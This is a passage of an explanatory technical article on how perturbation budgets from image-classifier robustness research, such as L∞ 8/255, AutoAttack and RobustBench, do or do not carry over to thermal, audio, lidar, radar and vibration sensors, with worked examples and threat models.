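# Image-classifier perturbation limits as robustness thresholds for thermal, audio, lidar and other sensors

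## What a perturbation budget is, and what it means to certify one

A perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that a test or proof allows an attacker to make. Researchers use budgets to measure how easily an attacker can force a wrong label from an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. Each budget has a size, written ε, and a rule for measuring that size. Under the best-known budget, the attacker can change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit usually written 8/255.

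Engineers also use classifiers with sensors that do not record visible light, such as thermal cameras, microphones, lidar, radar and vibration sensors. Anyone writing a robustness requirement for such a product can easily copy the perturbation budgets used for image classifiers. Whether a copied budget is meaningful depends on what it measures and where in the system the attacker acts.

### Measuring a change

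An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The alteration, called the perturbation, can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network mislabel pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also described an attack that is not strictly an adversarial example, in which a speech recogniser detects a spoken command in a recording that sounds like noise to people. The recording falls outside the definition because it does not closely resemble any original input.

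"Slightly" needs a number, and a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, supplies one. Take a sensor that delivers four values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker who alters two of them:

- original input: (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90)
- altered input: (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90)
- perturbation: (+0.03, 0, −0.04, 0)

| Norm | Calculation | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| L∞: the largest change to any single value | max(0.03, 0, 0.04, 0) | 0.04 |
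| L2: the root of the summed squares | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) | 0.05 |
| L0: the number of values changed | two of the four | 2 |

L0 is called a norm only by custom, since doubling every change doesn't double the number of changed values. A budget is incomplete without its norm, because the same alteration can fit an L∞ budget of 0.04 but exceed an L2 budget of 0.04. The budget also needs a scale. Carlini and Wagner report distances on a 0-to-1 scale, where changing a greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.0. On the raw scale of the image file, the same change counts as 255.

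The norm ball around a starting input x is the set of all inputs x′ within a given budget ε of x, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates this for an input with only two values, where the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. An attacker who changes all four values above by the full L∞ budget of 0.04 reaches a corner of the L∞ ball, at an L2 distance of 0.04 × √4 = 0.08 from x. With d values the factor is √d, or about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

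*Position*, a critique of certified robustness by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), gives the general rule for converting a guarantee from one norm to another. A guarantee that covers every change up to an L2 distance r covers L∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For the image just described, an L2 guarantee of 0.5 therefore covers a simultaneous change of about 0.0013 to every value, a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

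### Three uses of one number

Researchers use a budget as a test setting. Two groups that attack their models with the same ε under the same norm can compare their results. For this comparison, ε has to be large enough to separate good models from poor ones, but it need not match anything a real attacker can do.

A budget can also describe how large a set of inputs a certificate covers. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same, or within bounds, for every input in that set. When the set is a norm ball around one input, its radius is called the certified radius. This radius may differ between inputs because some are closer than others to the point where the label changes.

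A regulator or buyer can also use a budget as a pass mark, rejecting a product if any change up to size ε makes it fail. The pass mark must be based on what attackers can do where the product will operate and how many failures its users can tolerate.

Suppose a supplier sells a classifier that reports whether a thermal image contains a pedestrian. The supplier attacks it with an L∞ budget of 8/255, because published image models use that number, and finds that it still labels 70% of the test images correctly. The buyer takes this as evidence that small disturbances do no harm and writes "robust at 8/255" into the contract. But the camera's software maps a chosen temperature range onto the 0-to-255 scale, so the same budget allows a change of 3.8 °C when the range is 120 °C and only 0.6 °C when it is 20 °C. A pedestrian carrying a hot-water bottle would exceed the budget at either setting.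 The clause also omits the 30% of test images that the model got wrong under attack. The supplier could still have used 8/255 as a test setting to rank two versions of the model.

Certified radii can be misread in the same way. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2, for example, means little by itself, because all the samples in a dataset might lie within that distance of the input, or none might.

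### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within the budget. The attack searches for an input that the model misclassifies, but it can miss one that exists, so robust accuracy can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it.

The overstatement can be large. Defensive distillation, a training method in which a second network learns from the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, and succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The defence had not changed, so the earlier figure had understated its failure rate on those images by a factor of 200.

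Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that looks for a proof, has shown that no input in the norm ball receives another label. It is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy under perturbations within that ball. The property to prove is local robustness. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) define a model F as locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

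Li and colleagues recast this as a minimisation. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. For each rival class, the verifier minimises the correct class's lead over that rival across all inputs in the ball. If the smallest lead is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball can change the label.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for large networks, so most practical methods compute a lower bound on it. One example is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the range of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. If the lower bound is positive, the proof holds. If it is negative, the verifier returns "not verified", which may mean that the model is fragile at that input or that the method is too coarse. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, also has a stated chance of error. Li and colleagues use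 α for the maximum probability of certifying an input that is not robust, for instance 0.1%.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, a model labels 900 correctly without perturbation. An attack makes it misclassify 250 of these, so its robust accuracy is 65%. The verifier finds proofs for 550, so the model's certified accuracy is 55%. The true share of inputs on which no attack within the budget can succeed is therefore between 55% and 65%. For the remaining 100 inputs, the attack failed and the verifier found no proof. With a probabilistic verifier and an α of 0.1%, on average at most one of the 1,000 inputs would receive a false certificate.

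Both percentages describe only those 1,000 inputs. To extend them to new inputs, Mangal and colleagues point to standard statistical results such as Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence, it lowers a share measured on 1,000 inputs by about 4 percentage points, so a measured 55% supports a claim of at least 51%. That claim covers only inputs that come from the same conditions as the test set, so a thermal test set recorded in winter doesn't support it for images recorded in July.

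### A certificate is not an approval

"Certification" has an older meaning in product regulation. ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", as quoted in *What is certification?* (2021), a page of the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF). BSI, the British standards body, places it within conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. "Approval" is a safer word for a regulator's, assessor's or buyer's decision to accept a product, because it reserves "certificate" for the mathematical guarantee.

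A model can earn a certificate for every input and still have low accuracy. Cullen and colleagues describe a deliberately useless example that returns the same class for every input, with the same confidence of 0.75. No perturbation changes the label, so every input is certified. Certified accuracy would still be low, because it counts only correct labels. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that would receive a different label. It does not establish that the present label is right or that nobody tampered with the input beforehand, so even an adversarial example can have a certificate.

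Mangal and colleagues emphasize that a system can run the verifier on each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the verifier finds no proof. If an attacker has shifted the input by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the shifted input to a radius of ε, then the original lies inside the certified ball and the model gives the same label it would have given without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they doubt that real attackers stay within ε, and they expect readers to mistake "certified" for blanket protection. The doubt about attackers is serious for sensors, because whether an attacker stays within ε depends on physics and on access to the device, which a proof about the network cannot determine.

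Approval also concerns more than a perturbation budget. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that ISO/IEC standards define an AI system's robustness by how well it maintains its performance under any circumstances, including external interference and harsh environments. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns noise, ageing hardware and changed conditions. A certificate for a norm ball covers every change inside the ball, whatever the cause, and none outside it. An assessor can use it as one piece of evidence about one component.

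### Where an attacker can enter

A classifier receives numbers produced by a signal chain, the path from the physical scene through the sensor, its electronics and its preprocessing to the model's input. *SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on sensor circuitry, describes the usual order. A transducer, the sensing element, turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. Analog circuits amplify and filter that signal, and a converter turns it into numbers. Software then rescales, crops or otherwise transforms the numbers before the model receives them.

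The scene differs from sensor to sensor. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, which software can use to estimate their temperature. A microphone measures the rapid changes in air pressure that people hear as sound. Lidar emits infrared laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from their reflections, while radar emits radio waves and uses the echoes to calculate the distance, speed and direction of objects (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles). A vibration sensor, often an accelerometer, measures the acceleration of the surface it is mounted on.

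An attacker can enter this chain at four points.

Yan and colleagues give the example of a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, a simple temperature sensor. The thermocouple accurately measures the heated air around it but gives the wrong temperature for the room. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey, observes that physical infrared attacks on vehicles with thermal cameras bypass the computer entirely.

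In signal injection, the attacker sends false energy into the sensing element itself. *Sensor Security* (2022) distinguishes this from altering the scene, using a pressure sensor as an example. Changing the pressure in the room alters the scene, while driving the sensor's diaphragm directly is injection. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware flaws, classifies injection by the energy used. The energy may be of the intended kind but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound sent into a microphone built for 20 Hz to 20 kHz. It may also be of another kind, such as a modulated laser beam that the same microphone turns into a voice command.

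An attacker with access to a cable, a network or a stored file can alter the digitised signal after conversion. Cryptography can protect the signal at this stage, but it does not protect the sensor, which can remain vulnerable, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out.

The norm budgets of image research apply to the model's input, the values that the network receives. Mangal and colleagues report critics' objections that such a budget assumes the attacker controls every input value, which few real attackers do, and that it limits the attacker to a small norm ball, which no real attacker has to stay within.

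A limit set at one stage must be converted before it applies at another. Yan and colleagues write each stage as a function, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ), where xᵢ is the incoming signal and nᵢ is noise, and they model an attack as deliberate noise added at one or more stages. Converting a limit means following it through every function in between, some of which saturate or shift frequencies. Once a light detector has reached its maximum reading, doubling the light does not change the data. A converter that takes fₛ samples a second records a tone of frequency f above fₛ/2 at |f − k·fₛ|, where k is f/fₛ rounded to the nearest whole number. An accelerometer that takes 1,000 samples a second therefore records a 1,010 Hz tone as a 10 Hz vibration, unless a filter removes the tone first.

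## How the image limits were chosen and became benchmarks

An early argument for a perturbation budget in image research relied on the limited precision of sensors and file formats. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a classifier should not change its answer over a difference this small, and they wanted ε to be small enough that the sensor or file format would discard the perturbation.

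They also explained why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a 224 by 224 colour image and an ε of 1/255, the total grows by about 590m, although the L∞ size of the change is only 1/255.

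Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

### Where the numbers came from

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM on ImageNet with an ε of 0.007. This is the smallest possible change in an 8-bit pixel value, and it differs from 1/255 (0.0039) because GoogLeNet, the network they attacked, rescales the pixel values.

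"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a far larger limit, 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel precision can't justify a change that large, which is about 64 brightness levels. The paper argues instead that an MNIST pixel records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with perturbations within a range 0.5 wide, and that people can still read the altered digits. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the paper uses a limit of 0.1 on preprocessed images and gives no reason for it.

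The benchmark values of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 appear in the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained networks on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training, and wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, x is an image, y is its label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations δ. The attacker looks for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack tested. On MNIST the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%.

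Mądry and colleagues wanted S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity, and they described the L∞ ball as a natural notion that others had already studied. They give no reason in the main text for choosing 0.3 or 8. A limit of 8 pixel-value steps was within the range researchers were already using. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, cites ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues with ε between 2 and 32.

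Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label. This puts an upper bound on useful limits, but training failed well below it. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to retrain the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, with no success above 0.3. So 0.3 may have been about the most that this method could handle, although Mądry and colleagues do not give that as their reason for choosing it.

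The origins of the other two common budgets, L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, are harder to trace. Both were in use by 2019, when Engstrom and colleagues published scores at each. Croce and Hein used them without giving a reason in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020).

| Budget | Images | Early source | Reason given for the size |
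|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, smallest bit (0.007 after rescaling) | ImageNet | Goodfellow and colleagues | Storage discards anything smaller |
| L∞ 0.25 (about 64 steps of 255) | MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues | Pixels are ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits |
| L∞ 0.3 (about 77 steps) | MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | None in the main text |
| L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | None in the main text |
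| L∞ 4/255 | ImageNet | In use by 2019 | None in Croce and Hein |
| L2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | In use by 2019 | None in Croce and Hein |

The L2 limit of 0.5 and the 8/255 limit allow different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. But an attacker can change a single value by half its range and stay within the L2 limit.

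The numbers probably became standard more through publicity than through argument. Mądry and colleagues released their code and challenged other researchers to break their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Researchers commonly began testing new attacks on those networks, and their results were comparable only if they all used the same ε.

### RobustBench and the label rule

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the leaderboard's perturbation limits at L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits apply to an attacker who knows everything about the model.

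Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work and stated the principle behind them, which is that no change within the budget should alter the true label of any ordinary input. Otherwise, the benchmark could penalize a model for correctly classifying a picture that now shows something else.

But the rule only sets an upper limit. If 8/255 satisfies it, so does 5/255, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The limit also depends on the classes. If a classifier sorts temperature readings into "above 80 °C" and "below 80 °C", some readings will be so close to 80 °C that even a tiny change gives them a different correct label, so no budget satisfies the rule for every input.

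### AutoAttack, step by step

RobustBench scores its L∞ and L2 entries with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. Most researchers had relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training. PGD takes repeated small FGSM steps and moves the image back into the norm ball whenever it leaves.

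Croce and Hein found that PGD is weakened by its fixed step size and by its usual loss, cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct class. When a model is extremely confident, this loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, avoids this by dividing one gap between class scores by another. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's decisions nor the DLR loss, but it reduces cross-entropy from about 0.05 to practically zero.

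AutoAttack then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs an automatic version of PGD for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at 2ε, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. At steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, the program checks its progress. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.
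2. It repeats this search with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, trying the nine with the highest scores.
3. It runs FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
4. It runs Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

RobustBench runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and all four attacks fail.

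Combining attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model. FAB did not fool the model on any image it had labelled correctly, and the better of the two PGD searches lowered its accuracy only to 32.34%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack set to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues later restarted Square Attack 30 times and reached 7.40%, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by 11 points. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

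### Which models may enter

Croce and colleagues admit a model to RobustBench only if it meets three conditions. Its gradients must generally be non-zero, which rules out models that round their inputs so coarsely that a gradient attack has no gradient to use. It must always give the same output for the same input. And it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, since computing gradients through that process is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Developers must also publish a paper about the method and share the trained model, though RobustBench can temporarily list a model as unverified if they haven't shared it.

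The three conditions exist because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues accept that the conditions could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

The conditions also limit who can use the procedure. Randomized smoothing, which can produce certified radii, does not meet the second condition. A sensor product whose model includes coarse rounding or a hard threshold may not meet the first. Its AutoAttack score could then be much too high, so its supplier would need attacks written for that model.

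### What a shared budget made possible

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that contained no random element. Under AutoAttack, 48 of them had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93% for one CIFAR-10 model and from 64.25% to zero for an MNIST model. Readers of the original papers could not easily spot these failures, because each group had chosen and tuned its own attack.

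A shared budget also lets researchers measure progress. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues had 59.53%. In the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues reported that the leading RobustBench entry, from March 2021, scored 66.56%, with 92.23% on unaltered images. On ImageNet at 4/255, the one model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scored 27.6%. RobustBench accepts new entries continually, so these scores don't show how the best models of 2026 perform. A requirement that cites a RobustBench score should use the live leaderboard and give the date.

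### One point on a curve

Robust accuracy falls as the perturbation limit ε grows, but a leaderboard with a fixed ε reports accuracy at only one limit. Suppose model A scores 60% at 8/255 and 5% at 12/255, while model B scores 55% and 45%. A leaderboard that uses 8/255 ranks A first, but a buyer who expects changes of up to 12/255 should choose B.

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at several values of the perturbation limit ε and found that its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3, the value used in training. A supplier who trains and tests at a single value can't assume that accuracy will fall gradually beyond it.

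Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttackBench* for using the whole curve of success rate against ε. They criticise RobustBench for testing at a "single, arbitrary perturbation budget". Their benchmark ranks attacks instead of models. Checking whether an attack keeps succeeding as the budget grows is a useful way to find mistakes, and a success rate at one ε doesn't show this. With no limit on ε, an attack should succeed every time because the attacker could replace the whole image, but one L∞ implementation succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

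To rank attacks, Cinà and colleagues first record the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Together these give the curve of an imaginary best attack. They compare each real attack with it using the area under the curve:

score = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. For a model with 90% accuracy and an ε₀ of 20 steps, ρε₀ is 18. If the area is 8 for the best attack and 10 for another, the other attack scores (18 − 10)/(18 − 8) = 0.8.

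Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each one 2,000 passes through the model per image. Two implementations of the automatic PGD that AutoAttack uses, both run on ImageNet under L∞, scored 97% with the DLR loss and 39.1% with cross-entropy. A test report that gives only the attack's name and ε therefore leaves out details that can decide the result. No single attack reached 100% across all the models, which supports AutoAttack's use of several attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same framework to choose attacks for robustness tests.

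A curve takes more computing time than a single test and doesn't establish which budget is acceptable. But it has a practical advantage for sensors, because an engineer who later works out that a real attacker can reach 3 steps, or 20, can read the result off the curve without repeating the test.

An average over all images also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely by class and was especially low for "deer" under L∞ attacks. A buyer concerned with pedestrians needs the robust accuracy for that class.

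### Larger images and visible attacks

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) doubted that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images apply to larger ones. They also considered perturbations of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because a simple program could detect the altered images.

Lorenz and colleagues trained one type of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted into four hair colours. They shrank the ImageNet pictures and the portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. Then they attacked each network with AutoAttack and five other methods, and trained detectors to recognise the altered images. The detectors used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns. One version analysed only the image, while another also used the network's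 internal responses to it. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector.

On ImageNet, AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network every time, but few of its images escaped the image-only detector. The share fell from 11% at 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. At 128 pixels, the results for smaller budgets and for two other attacks were:

| Attack on 128-pixel ImageNet | Escaped the image-only detector | Escaped the detector with network responses |
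|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | 44.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepFool | 51.7% | 46.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 41.3% | 53.3% |

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and they escaped detection about half the time at every image size. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack is a poor guide to practical risk even at smaller budgets. Their figures support this for the detector that used the network's responses, but AutoAttack at 1/255 did about as well as the other two attacks against the image-only detector.

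The study has three more serious limitations. Lorenz and colleagues tested only networks without adversarial training, which a very small change can fool. RobustBench is meant to rank hardened networks, which take larger changes to fool. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, as a real attacker might. The success measure also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would get a perfect score. The published scores for the image-only detector at 128 pixels imply about one false alarm for every three altered images, too many for most products. The detector with access to the network's responses raised about one for every 30.

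Their results show that the same ε can be a harder test on larger images. At half a step, 0.5/255, AutoAttack fooled the same type of hair-colour network on 10.9% of portraits at 32 pixels, 28.1% at 64 and 62.0% at 128. This fits the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up, because a 128-pixel image has 16 times as many values as a 32-pixel one. A thermal camera or a microphone may deliver far more or far fewer values than a CIFAR-10 image, so applying 8/255 to its data would not make the test equally difficult.

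### Robustness to other kinds of change

A model that resists L∞ changes may still fail when an attacker changes the input in some other way. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied whether one model can resist several kinds of change at once. Besides L∞ and L2, they used the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and small rotations and shifts of the image.

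They began with an artificial task in which a classifier that resists one kind of change is vulnerable to another. Each input has one strong value and 10,000 weak ones. The strong value is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak value averages +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak values is right about 97.7% of the time.

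An L∞ attacker who can move every value by 0.04 reverses the averages of all the weak values but hardly affects the strong one. An L1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong value from +1 to −1, but spreading that total over the weak values would move each by only 0.0002. Whether a classifier relies on the strong value or the weak ones, one of the attackers defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts.

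Results on real images are less extreme. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against several kinds of change, error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained against one kind. The worst case was an MNIST network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that needed no gradients. Training had hidden the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks rely on without making the network robust to those attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from random points, so some of their accuracies could be too high.

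This casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' more hopeful finding that their L∞-trained MNIST network also kept good accuracy under large L2 changes. They measured that accuracy with PGD, a gradient attack, and Tramèr and Boneh found that L∞ training on MNIST can mask the gradients that such attacks need in other norms.

Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on images with common defects such as noise and blur. Part of this may reflect better models overall, since robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy often rose together. The L∞-trained models were worse at recognising when a picture belonged to none of their classes. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Gilmer and colleagues had already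 criticised such limits on security grounds.

Testing each kind of change separately can miss attacks that combine them. Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that use part of one budget and part of another. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes gave the attacker little extra on CIFAR-10, but mixing L∞ noise with a rotation or shift did more damage than either alone, even though both were scaled down. A supplier could therefore sell a model that passes separate tests for noise and camera movement but fails when smaller amounts of both occur together.

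## Describing the attacker and setting a limit in physical units

The right size for a perturbation budget depends on what the attacker wants and can do, which most defence research on image classifiers left unspecified. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules, which they call the standard rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by up to ε under some norm, and wins if the model then mislabels it. Researchers usually keep ε small so that nobody will notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to go unnoticed in this way and found no convincing example.

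### What the attacker is free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may feed to the model, from the most restricted to the least:

1. Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
2. Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers will put up with it.
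3. Non-suspicious input: the attacker may present anything that looks real to a person. Someone on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
4. Content-constrained input: the attacker may present anything that carries a required payload. Spam must still deliver its advertisement, and malware must still run.
5. Unconstrained input: the attacker may present anything at all, like a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

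Defence papers often justify the standard rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. Similarly, a driver trying to defeat a licence-plate camera could coat the plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph.

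An attacker can succeed without altering the input, by waiting for the model to make a mistake. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered images, so this attacker would succeed about once in eight attempts. Many defences raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a content-preserving attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had failed to break within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They let the attacker change the background freely but not the digit or a narrow margin around it. All of these attacks fooled the network. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, fooled it in a median of six tries without any knowledge of the model.

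Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought that an ordinary test set does not represent real use either, and that attackers care less about how many errors a model has than about whether they can find one and repeat it. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers are present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

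A buyer can make the same calculation. Suppose hardening lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 47 points under attack. Hardening then reduces total errors if attacks make up more than 3/(3 + 47) = 6% of inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 3/(3 + 470), or about 0.6%. The 47-point gain must be measured against an attack that someone would really use, and the standard rules don't ensure this.

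### Imperceptible to whom?

Norms are a poor measure of what people can see, even in photographs. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Raw lidar and radio data usually have no human observer. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, report a dispute over whether norms mean anything outside vision, and they call the attacker's budget "self-imposed". An engineer who no longer bases the limit on imperceptibility has to find out what else restrains the attacker.

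Sometimes the attacker's own purpose limits the perturbation. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, studied an attacker who transmits a signal and wants to hide its modulation, the scheme that encodes bits in a radio wave, from an eavesdropper's classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation to the signal, but the intended receiver must still be able to read the message, so they measured the bit errors the attack caused at that receiver. With a simple modulation and a perturbation at about a sixth of the signal's power, the transmitter needed roughly 60% more power to keep the error rate unchanged. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) bounds its radio perturbations for the same reason.

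The observer can also be a machine. Some control systems compare each reading with one from a second sensor or with a prediction, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. The largest difference that doesn't set off the alarm is a limit on the attacker, and an engineer can read it from the monitor's settings.

People may also notice the attacker's equipment rather than the data. In their survey of sensor hardware flaws, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues rate attacks partly by whether the device is hand-held, fits in a backpack or needs a fixed installation. They add that powerful ultrasound can produce audible sound on its way to the target. How much the risk of being noticed restrains an attacker depends on the site, since a loudspeaker that would attract attention in an office may go unnoticed in an empty building.

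### Four threats and how well a norm ball fits them

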